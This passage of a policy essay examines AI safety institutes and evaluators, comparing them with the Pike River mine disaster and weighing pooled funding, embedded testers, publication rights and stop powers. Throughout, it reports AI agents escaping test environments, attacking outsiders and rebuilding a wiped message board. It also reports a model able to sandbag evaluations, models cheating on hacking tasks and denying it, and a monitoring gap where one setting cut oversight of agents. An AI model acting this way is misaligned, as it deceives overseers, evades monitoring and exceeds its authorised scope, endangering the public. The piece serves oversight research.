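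Neither state sends inspectors. An attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its published plan, but must first find out about the breach. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and they may be the state's best source of information. The law also defines a critical incident narrowly. For example, it counts loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers but hurt nobody, the developer could argue that this was not a reportable incident of that kind.

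The federal government has tried to override state laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace many state rules with a national framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can override one. But a state that expects to lose money or face a lawsuit has a reason to enforce its law gently in the meantime.

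### Powers in reserve

It is too early to conclude much from a low number of penalties. The European regulatory powers took effect four months ago, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary will be anonymized, so outsiders cannot yet compare the incidents companies reported with the state's response.

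The AI Office's handling of the escaped agents is better evidence, because the Office knew of a problem, received an inadequate answer, and responded with a formal demand. That counts against calling it a facilitative regulator, despite its stated preference for dialogue. It has not yet shown that it will penalize a company. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's first months of enforcement will shape whether providers take the code of practice seriously.

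An investigation could succeed without a fine if the companies secured their test environments and the AI Office checked that they had. If the Commission instead closed the matter based on the companies' written assurances, its right to examine their models would have made little difference.

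## Does the comparison with Pike River hold for AI?

The European AI Office can compel developers, so the comparison with Pike River mainly concerns the British and American institutes, which cannot. It depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A regulator that relies on firms' goodwill asks less of them and acts later than it otherwise would.
2. When the hazard is catastrophic, experience does not correct this in time.
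3. AI safety institutes rely on developers' goodwill in the relevant way.

The institutes' oversight is therefore likely to fail when it matters most, when an institute has found a serious danger in a model and the developer still wants to release it.

### Do regulators that rely on goodwill ask for less?

Coal mines are very different from language models, but Black (2014), a law professor, argued in *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* that lessons from one industry can apply to another. She compared Pike River with the Deepwater Horizon blowout, an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the British government's £46 billion rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland, and an epidemic of leaky buildings in New Zealand. She called each one a regulatory disaster, meaning a catastrophe that happened partly because the system meant to prevent it was badly designed or run.

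She found six kinds of cause: people's incentives, how regulators and firms were organised, weak regulatory strategies, misunderstandings of the risk, confused communication, and problems of trust and accountability. In all five cases, investigators criticised the regulators for not questioning firms' information enough, acting too slowly on known problems, or not making clear when formal action would follow.

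The Royal Bank of Scotland is the clearest example of misplaced goodwill. From 2006 Britain's financial regulator gave a "regulatory dividend" of less intensive supervision to firms that had good controls and dealt openly with it. The bank received the dividend shortly before it collapsed. In its own review, the regulator later called the idea "flawed" and "potentially dangerous", because openness should have been a minimum requirement rather than something to reward.

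Scholz showed that rewarding cooperation can make firms behave better, which seems to contradict this, but the rewards were different. Scholz's cooperative firms got lighter treatment for the faults the agency found, while the bank got less scrutiny, which made faults harder to find. An AI institute would make the same mistake if it tested a helpful company's models less thoroughly than other companies'. Black also notes that the dividend may have been a way to cope with too few supervisors, so it may not have come only from trust.

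The five regulators worked under very different rules. American offshore drilling had detailed rules that had gone out of date, while New Zealand's mines had broad duties with little guidance. Regulation failed in similar ways under both, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one industry or one style of rule. However, Black's six causes are so broad that almost any struggling organisation would show some of them, so finding poor incentives at an AI institute would not show that it was heading for a disaster.

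Another problem is that Black chose these cases because they were uncontroversial disasters with thorough independent investigations. That is a sensible way to learn how regulators fail, but it can't show how often a particular kind of regulator fails. Suppose that 80 out of 100 regulators are facilitative and that 5 per cent of regulators of either kind have a disaster. Four of the five disasters will happen under facilitative regulators, so someone who studied only the disasters might blame facilitation, although it made no difference to the disaster rate.

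The missing cases are facilitative regulators that never failed visibly. Some may be good, because firms tell them things that a harsher regulator would never hear. Others may be bad but lucky, since a bad regulator of a catastrophic hazard will often go ten years without an accident. Studying more inquiry reports would not help separate the two groups, because neither has had an inquiry.

Evidence from cases other than disasters is mixed. Auditors who were not responding to a catastrophe found regulators in Norway and at the American aviation agency too patient, but these auditors had also picked troubled cases. Makkai and Braithwaite found that nursing home inspectors' sympathy for the industry explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules. The evidence therefore supports the first premise well as an account of how oversight can fail, but much less well as a general tendency.

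### Does experience correct the mistake in time?

A defender of the institutes could reply that AI offers far more chances to learn than mining does. Companies release new models every few weeks, and small failures are common. The agents that attacked outsiders during tests at OpenAI and AISI apparently killed nobody, and AISI promised tighter controls afterwards. In October President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, so the government should learn about more of them.

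Small failures help prevent a large one only if somebody understands them in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped a message board that the agents used to communicate, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. OpenAI took about two months to understand the traffic, even with full access to its own systems. An outside tester who sees a model for a week or two before its release would have had to understand such traffic much faster.

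Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a warning from a scientific panel set up by the United Nations that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable systems. In a mine, by contrast, methane ignites at the same concentrations even when the operation changes, as Pike River's did when it began hydro mining.

Unlike methane, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. The company had not found that the model did this unprompted, and thought it better behaved overall than its predecessor. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish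 that a model is reliable in other settings. At Pike River, by contrast, the gas readings gave warning of danger and were not deliberately distorted, except where workers had bypassed the sensors.

How well the second premise holds depends on the danger. Hacking ability has grown over many models, and each has given testers and defenders something to learn from, so a lenient institute might learn from experience and correct itself in time. It could not do so if the first serious failure were a model helping someone start an epidemic.

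Some disasters would happen even under a strict regulator. The vapour cloud at Buncefield exploded with much greater force than experts had expected, and Black writes that investigators still could not fully explain why. If an AI disaster came from something nobody understood, goodwill between the institute and the company would not have caused it.

### Do the institutes rely on goodwill in the same way?

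The argument uses "goodwill" to describe two different situations. New Zealand's inspectors could have closed the mine but chose to rely on the company's cooperation, whereas AISI and the American centre rely on cooperation because they have no legal alternative. The inspectors' leniency came largely from policy and habit, while any leniency by the institutes would come from fear of losing access. Pike River is therefore weak evidence about the institutes' motives. The American thrift regulator, which could lose its largest bank, and the British body that manufacturers paid to certify their building products are closer comparisons.

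The difference also matters for blame, because an institute cannot neglect a power it lacks, and its staff may be doing everything the law allows. But that does not make the public any safer, and testing could make matters worse if people mistook it for control. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to check a system from the authority to stop it.

In its report on its own incident, the AI Security Institute described its role as "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public", which could be misread to mean that somebody then has to deal with those risks. Rost points out that if a developer refuses to give AISI early access, nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. In America, President Trump asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor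 them. The government's testing framework was still secret that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Ministers could also mistake testing for control, with worse consequences, because they might decide that a law is unnecessary. It is unclear how many people make this mistake. Britain's government was seeking powers over AI companies by October 2026, which suggests that its ministers know the difference.

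### Specialists who look for trouble

The institutes' staff are much better equipped than the two men who covered New Zealand's mines, quarries and tunnels. AISI's scientists can check one another's reasoning, whereas Michael Firmin had no fellow mines inspector to ask about the underground fan. A team like AISI's would probably have read and understood the mine's gas records.

Companies still know more about their models than the institutes do, since they trained them and have watched them for months. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Keeping that promise would narrow the gap in knowledge but not close it. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who designed them, as Rost observes, but there is no comparable way to measure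 what a model can do.

Expertise also doesn't determine how an official responds to bad news. Kevin Poynter had enough training to see that a 100-metre ladder was a poor emergency exit. Switzerland's financial regulator had expert staff and wide powers, and had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it used many of its powers but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

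A better defence of the institutes is that their testers set out to find faults. New Zealand's inspectors arranged their visits with the mine and mostly looked around. AISI tries to make models misbehave and publishes some of what it finds. In July it reported models that had cheated on hacking tasks, most of which would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

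GPT-6 Astra is an even better example, because AISI's findings conflicted with the company's. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it said Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But in AISI's simulations, Astra carried out attacks outside its task in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

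Both results may be right, since OpenAI's evidence included more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own work, while AISI tested hacking with the company's filters switched off. AISI also warned that Astra may have acted as it did because it had detected the simulation. But an institute that simply trusted the developer would have had no second result to compare, and Poynter had none for most of his dealings with Pike River.

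AISI published its results only after the release, so the premise that such bodies act late still holds, but the premise that they ask for little looks doubtful in this case. Outsiders do not know what AISI told OpenAI before 3 September, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

### The price of access

The institutes have a defence that New Zealand's inspectors did not, because they might see nothing without the companies' cooperation. Poynter, one of those inspectors, could have demanded the gas records, but an AI institute that insists too hard may lose access to the model.

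Whether tact is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces an institute's influence. Suppose companies are about to release ten models, each with a serious fault. A tactful institute sees nine of them and gets half repaired, or 4.5 on average. A blunt institute sees only six, but its warnings are harder to ignore, so it gets 80 per cent repaired, or 4.8 on average. The two do about equally well. If the blunt institute saw only five models, it would get only four repaired on average, and tact would be better.

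These figures are invented, but they show that an institute can have a good reason to be gentle. They don't account for which companies would stop cooperating with a blunt institute. Those with the worst faults would probably be overrepresented, because they have the most to gain from leaving. On the other hand, a tactful institute may slowly become so mild that its warnings achieve nothing, even while its staff stay busy and its access looks like success.

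### A dangerous model and a Friday release

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Friday. On Wednesday the institute's testers find a way around the model's safeguards that would let an unskilled person break into hospital networks. The company's agreement with the institute is voluntary and does not mention publication. Fixing the fault would take a week.

The testers first have to decide how sure they are that the danger is serious. They have seen the attack work in a simulated network, but real hospitals may be better defended. If they wrongly call the danger serious, the company will take their next warning less seriously and may send them its next model later. They could instead write, truthfully, that the fault "warrants further study". An institute can therefore soften its finding without anyone lying and without the company asking it to.

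Suppose they write plainly that the company should wait. The company estimates that a week's delay would cost it $20 million. If criminals used the fault, lawsuits and lost customers would cost it $100 million, while hospitals and patients would suffer $2 billion of harm. It will wait if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 20 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, its own expected loss is $10 million, so it releases the model, although the expected harm to others is $200 million. Even honest and careful managers could make this choice if they counted only the company's costs.

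The warning could still work. If the testers' evidence raises the company's estimate from 10 to 30 per cent, the company will wait without being ordered to. Companies do sometimes hold back. For example, OpenAI withdrew a planned release of GPT-6.1 amid widespread security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Hale's report appeared the day after AISI published its findings on Astra, but the timing does not show that those findings were the reason for the withdrawal.

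If the company refuses, the director of the institute can call the minister on Thursday. The minister can call the chief executive, threaten a new law or do nothing. He may also be hoping that the company will build a data centre in his country. The White House was already influencing who could use new models in the summer of 2026, so a call from it might be enough, but a call from a smaller government might not be. If nobody persuades the company, it will release the model on Friday. The institute can then warn hospitals privately, but describing the fault in public would help attackers.

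Changing one condition at a time alters different people's choices.

**The institute can order a delay.** The company now has reason to offer a delay itself, or to send its models earlier to avoid a dispute two days before a release. But the legal power is enough only if the director will use it before she is certain. She has to sign an order that costs a company $20 million based on a simulation, and may have to defend it in court. Poynter had a comparable power and a similar worry, but he wrote a letter instead of using that power.

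**The institute has a right to publish.** It can announce on Friday that it found a serious unrepaired fault, without describing the fault. If the announcement would cost the company $15 million in lost business, releasing now has an expected cost of $25 million, compared with $20 million for waiting, so the company waits even though it still thinks an attack is unlikely. This works only if the company believes the institute would publish. It would also have less effect on a company whose customers don't read such announcements.

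**Another country's institute tests the model too.** If each institute has a 60 per cent chance of finding the fault and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 84 per cent. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because several institutes use the same software from AISI and may overlook the same things. A second institute also makes it harder for the first to soften a finding, since the second may report it plainly. But if the company can choose which institute gets the model, it may prefer the more lenient one, and the two could compete for access.

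### What would count for or against the comparison

Several observations would strengthen the comparison with Pike River:

- A leak or an inquiry reveals that a developer released a model after an institute had privately told it of a serious fault, and that the institute kept quiet.
- Early drafts of an institute's reports describe dangers more strongly than the published versions, although no new evidence arrived in between.
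- An institute is consistently harsher about models it can get without permission than about equally dangerous ones that it needs a company's help to test.
- Ministers cite voluntary tests as a reason not to legislate.
- Companies give an institute less access after critical reports, and no government request or other reason explains it.

Other observations would weaken the argument. One would be records showing that developers repeatedly delayed or changed releases because of an institute's warnings. Another would be an institute publishing damaging reports about its research partners year after year and keeping its access to their models. AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra is one such report, but a single report can't show a pattern. The first premise would also lose much of its support if researchers examined facilitative regulators that had never had a disaster and found that they caught and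 corrected serious faults as often as strict ones do.

The silence of the American centre is hard to place on either side, because outsiders do not know what caused it.

Even if AISI clearly failed, the cause might be hard to identify. Rost admits that his comparison of six ways of governing AI cannot separate the effects of weak institutions from those of very capable models, because the most capable models have the weakest oversight. If AISI missed a dangerous ability, it might have been reluctant to ask for more time, or the ability might have been too hard for any tester to find. The European AI Office could help distinguish these explanations, because it can examine many of the same models without the firms' permission. If it found dangers that AISI had missed, without having more time or better testers, AISI's dependence on the firms' goodwill would be a likely explanation. If both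 missed the same danger, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of testing.

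## Arrangements that could keep evaluators independent

If evaluators soften their findings because they depend on the companies they test, changing who chooses and pays them should change what they report. In the best experiment on this, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied the auditors who measured factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

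### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat required plants that might pollute heavily to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported a breach risked losing the client.

The economists worked with the board for two years on 473 plants. They left about half, picked at random, under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated the measurements at some of these plants, so every auditor knew somebody might check his figures. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

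Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when about 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were also more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

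The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. The improvement was modest, but the board had only begun to receive better information, and the limits and penalties had not changed.

The economists changed several things at once, so the trial cannot clearly show how much each one contributed. It also relied on conditions that AI evaluators lack. The law required the audits, and the board could close a plant. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the safety of the most advanced models. If only two teams are qualified to examine a company, both will expect to work with it again, even if assignments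 are random.

Repeat checks are harder too. A second engineer who measures the same chimney should get roughly the same figure, but if a second team finds a fault in a model, the first team may have missed it honestly. One solution is to test the testers on models with known faults. Forensic laboratories already do something similar by slipping simulated cases into their staff's ordinary work. Such a check can show what a team's tests miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model that showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated cyberattack.

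### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Several American states have turned to independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reviews the new laws. California will give such organisations official status, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut will approve up to five in a pilot, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit of catastrophic risks.

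The Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the developers, but the developer still hires the auditor, which resembles Gujarat's system before the experiment. Connecticut's reward for passing may also make a lenient verifier more attractive. Kalkar and colleagues compare this kind of market to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another, and investors relied on the result.

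Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund instead, which would work roughly as follows:

- Companies pay a fee set by law, on a sliding scale.
- An oversight body decides which verifiers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator assigns and pays them.
- Verifiers bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they need. A committee compares prices only among bids that are technically adequate.
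- A company can object to a verifier that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but cannot choose its own.
- Payment depends on completing the work. A verifier earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
- A reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original verifier can veto.

Compulsory fees already fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States. Voluntary funding protects independence less well. Meta, for example, finances the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put in $130 million to cover six years, but the board still depends on the company to add more.

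The proposal's four authors all belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so their field would gain from compulsory fees. The experience of the rating agencies still supports their proposal. A more serious problem is that a pooled fund makes evaluators depend on whoever controls it. If that is a government department, a minister who wants the industry to grow could appoint a lenient administrator. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the oversight body from political changes, perhaps by placing it outside government.

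Brundage and colleagues think research should come before choosing a payment model, because there is little evidence about the alternatives. They see promise in having insurers pay, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an insurer bears losses only up to the limit of its policy, so when a disaster could cause losses far above that limit, the insurer has much less interest than the public in an accurate audit.

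### Evaluators inside the company

Paying evaluators independently does not help if they cannot see what they need to. Most outside testers work with a model over the internet and learn little about how the company uses it internally. By contrast, in March 2026 a staff member from the research group METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting made the agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this would have been hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another fault, which had left some agents unmonitored, within a day of hearing about it.

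METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They got less access, and could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September. As part of this, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend making such arrangements permanent and compare them to resident inspection. At least two government inspectors are based at each American nuclear plant, and bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks.

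Those inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas an AI evaluator works under a contract that the company may decline to renew. Anthropic has also arranged embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring verifiers from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. American law restricts financial auditors in a similar way, because an auditor who hopes to win consulting work has a reason to be lenient.

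A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill, as the European Commission's powers do for its own testers. Kalkar and colleagues would add an arbitrator to settle disputes over what a verifier may see. A company that objected to a request would have to suggest an alternative. If the evidence was still insufficient, the verifier could report that, so a company could not pass verification by withholding evidence.

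Even an auditor with official backing can fail to get the information it needs. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside supplier for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency could not provide it reliably, completely or on time. The same could happen to a verifier examining a hospital's chatbot, because the hospital seldom knows how the developer built the model.

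### The right to publish

The terms of METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI let the company remove any non-public information from their report, except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. The evaluators disclosed this and discussed how much the redactions mattered. This let readers judge the report's limits, but they had to trust that OpenAI had not removed information to hide embarrassing findings.

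Amodei has proposed narrower terms, under which the company could remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or dangerous to security, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control, publish detailed reports at least every three months and say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The hard cases will be findings that are both embarrassing and sensitive, such as evidence that a monitoring system does not work. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication were already threatening the new evaluators' independence by mid-October.

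A weaker arrangement is an exit clause, which lets the company block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose that the review took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part. Readers might suspect bad findings whenever a report was not published, but they could infer little from its absence if some companies blocked reports only to protect trade secrets.

Evaluators have written their own rules. METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues recommend its rule that evaluators must not evaluate a company if they or their close family own stock in it. The forum has since endorsed embedded evaluation too, on conditions that include editorial control and no payment tied to the result.

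A common standard makes it harder for a company to play one evaluator off against another. If every member of the forum refuses to work without editorial control, the company must accept that condition or find an evaluator outside the forum. But no law requires evaluators to follow AEF-1, and the forum's members have to police themselves. A member that needs access may be tempted to accept worse terms.

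### Deadlines and the power to stop

A right to publish may be of little use if evaluators decide that a problem is serious only after the release. Evaluators can avoid open-ended agreements like those at Pike River by deciding in advance what counts as serious, who must be told, and by when. For example, an agreement might require testers to tell the company's board within a day if they find any way to bypass a model's safeguards that lets an unskilled person attack a hospital. A tester who found one could not just write that it "warrants further study".

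Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators report first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and finally, in the most serious cases, to a government body. METR's report on its work at Anthropic describes no such procedure. Anthropic fixed some faults quickly, but METR apparently had no agreed next step if the company had refused.

A trigger's usefulness depends on its threshold. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model, and be capable of killing at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Testers who had broken into a simulated hospital network might struggle to prove such a risk. Also, only the company can see many triggers, such as a change in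 what its internal agents are allowed to do, and it would have to report them against its own interest.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let outside evaluators, paid from a pooled fund, take a concern to a senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end of this process, someone who did not report to the chief executive could halt actions on a short published list: starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, and letting agents operate outside a closed test environment.

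The companies could agree to this by contract, without waiting for a law. New York's banks set a precedent before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. But a company facing a stop that threatened years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that lasting oversight needs legislation. They also propose that the stop take effect only after a set number of companies have signed, because a company that signed alone would fall behind its rivals.

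People who hold this power may also be afraid to use it, as Poynter was. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore require the evaluators to record decisions not to act, so that others could review them. They would also give the company a quick appeal, which would make a mistaken stop less harmful and perhaps make the evaluators less hesitant.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Evaluators who work inside a company for years may begin to see its problems as its staff do. Rotation replaces them before that happens. The best evidence for rotation comes from factories that supply global brands. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had audited the same factory before, though some of that difference may be due to improvements at the factory rather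 than leniency. They also reported fewer when the factory, rather than the brand buying from it, paid for the audit.

Rotating evaluators discards knowledge that takes time to acquire, and a small field has few replacements. The fault that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring shows how much such knowledge can matter. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less disruptive alternative, in which the embedded team's colleagues outside the company periodically review its findings. This would help if the team had become too trusting of what it saw, but less if it had stopped looking for problems.

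A cooling-off period addresses the risk that evaluators will favor a firm because they hope to work there. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for AI auditors, both before they join a firm they audited and before they audit a firm they worked for. However, Makkai and Braithwaite found that inspectors' career hopes explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules, which weakens the case for waiting periods. They could also discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators.

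A ban on evaluators joining the company they evaluated protects the public. Companies have their own reason to keep evaluators from joining a competitor, since evaluators learn trade secrets. An agreement that banned only moves to competitors could make matters worse, because the evaluated company would become one of the few places an evaluator could still go.

### A third party at the table

Each of these remedies leaves the evaluator and the company to deal with each other without a third party. Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism would give a public-interest group a place in the negotiations, all the information the regulator has, and the same right to take the company to court. To keep a fault quiet, a company would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Because a company might capture the group too, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete to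 replace it.

Coal mining offers some indirect evidence that unions can help by watching inspectors. American law lets miners' representatives accompany inspectors, and a union can use that right more effectively than workers on their own. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Alison Morantz found that unionised American mines had 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths than comparable mines without a union. But unions do much more than watch inspectors, and unionised mines may differ in other ways. Norway's offshore regulator met regularly with unions and still failed to check repairs properly.

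Choosing who should take the seat is harder for AI. Miners know their mine and suffer if it explodes, but the people a model might harm usually know nothing about it. Company staff know a lot but depend on the company for their jobs. Campaign groups disagree about whether catastrophes or everyday harms matter more.

None of the 2026 proposals goes as far as tripartism. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the company and the oversight body would see the full findings, while the public would get combined results from many evaluations and a short statement on each. This protects secrets, but an outsider who sees only the statement cannot tell whether negotiations weakened the finding behind it. A vetted representative bound by confidentiality could read the full report and say publicly whether the statement was fair.

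### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a larger change. They argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough to keep up with AI, and that industry standards leave political choices to people whom voters cannot remove. Under their proposal, the government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which could set requirements, monitor the company and fine it.

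For example, a government might want high confidence that a model could not help a terrorist make a biological weapon. An expert group would license firms that could test models to that standard, and would keep reviewing their methods. Because the firms would compete for customers, investors would have a reason to fund better testing tools. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would ever build such tools.

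One objection is that companies will pick the mildest regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, because one that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. This answer is convincing for self-driving cars, because a government can count the crashes involving each regulator's clients, but much less so for catastrophic hazards, where there are few accidents to count. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires expertise that the proposal assumes it lacks. It could run its own attacks on approved models, as Hadfield and Clark suggest for other technologies, but it would need skilled staff for that too.

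The small number of leading developers makes the problem worse. Hadfield and Clark want each field to have several regulators and companies to be able to switch between them easily. If five developers shared three regulators, one regulator might have only two clients and lose half its income if one of them left. Even the American thrift regulator got a far smaller share of its income from Washington Mutual. Assigning companies to regulators at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent companies from shopping for regulators, but it would remove much of the competition that the scheme depends on.

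### Access, speed, secrecy and independence

Evaluators tend to lose some independence when they get deeper access. A company may protect its secrets by supplying the evaluators' laptops, recording what they do and checking their notes before they leave. These precautions are reasonable, but they also let the company see which leads the evaluators are following. A tester who works from outside with an ordinary account has more freedom but sees far less.

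Evaluators with more access, for example to a company's source code, may also have to keep more of their reports private, because the details could help a competitor or an attacker. The public then has to rely on the evaluator's word, so it matters more that someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

Almost all of these arrangements conflict with the need for speed. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a quarterly report may describe a model the company has already replaced. Random assignment, security checks and arbitration all take time, and an evaluator who starts late will either find less or delay the release. A permanent team avoids much of this delay because it already has access and knows the systems, but it is also the most likely to grow close to the company.

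Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long each model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it, to show the time pressure on evaluators. They would also have the company state in advance which checks it must finish before the next step. Without such a rule, evaluators who run out of time must either submit an incomplete report or argue over the release date.

Evaluators could divide the work so that a permanent team gathers evidence inside the company and colleagues outside it decide what the evidence means and what to publish. The outside group would be paid from a pooled fund and rotated regularly. It would still depend on the permanent team to notice problems and report them. Other evaluators could check whether the team does so by making occasional unannounced visits, if the company has agreed beforehand to let them in.
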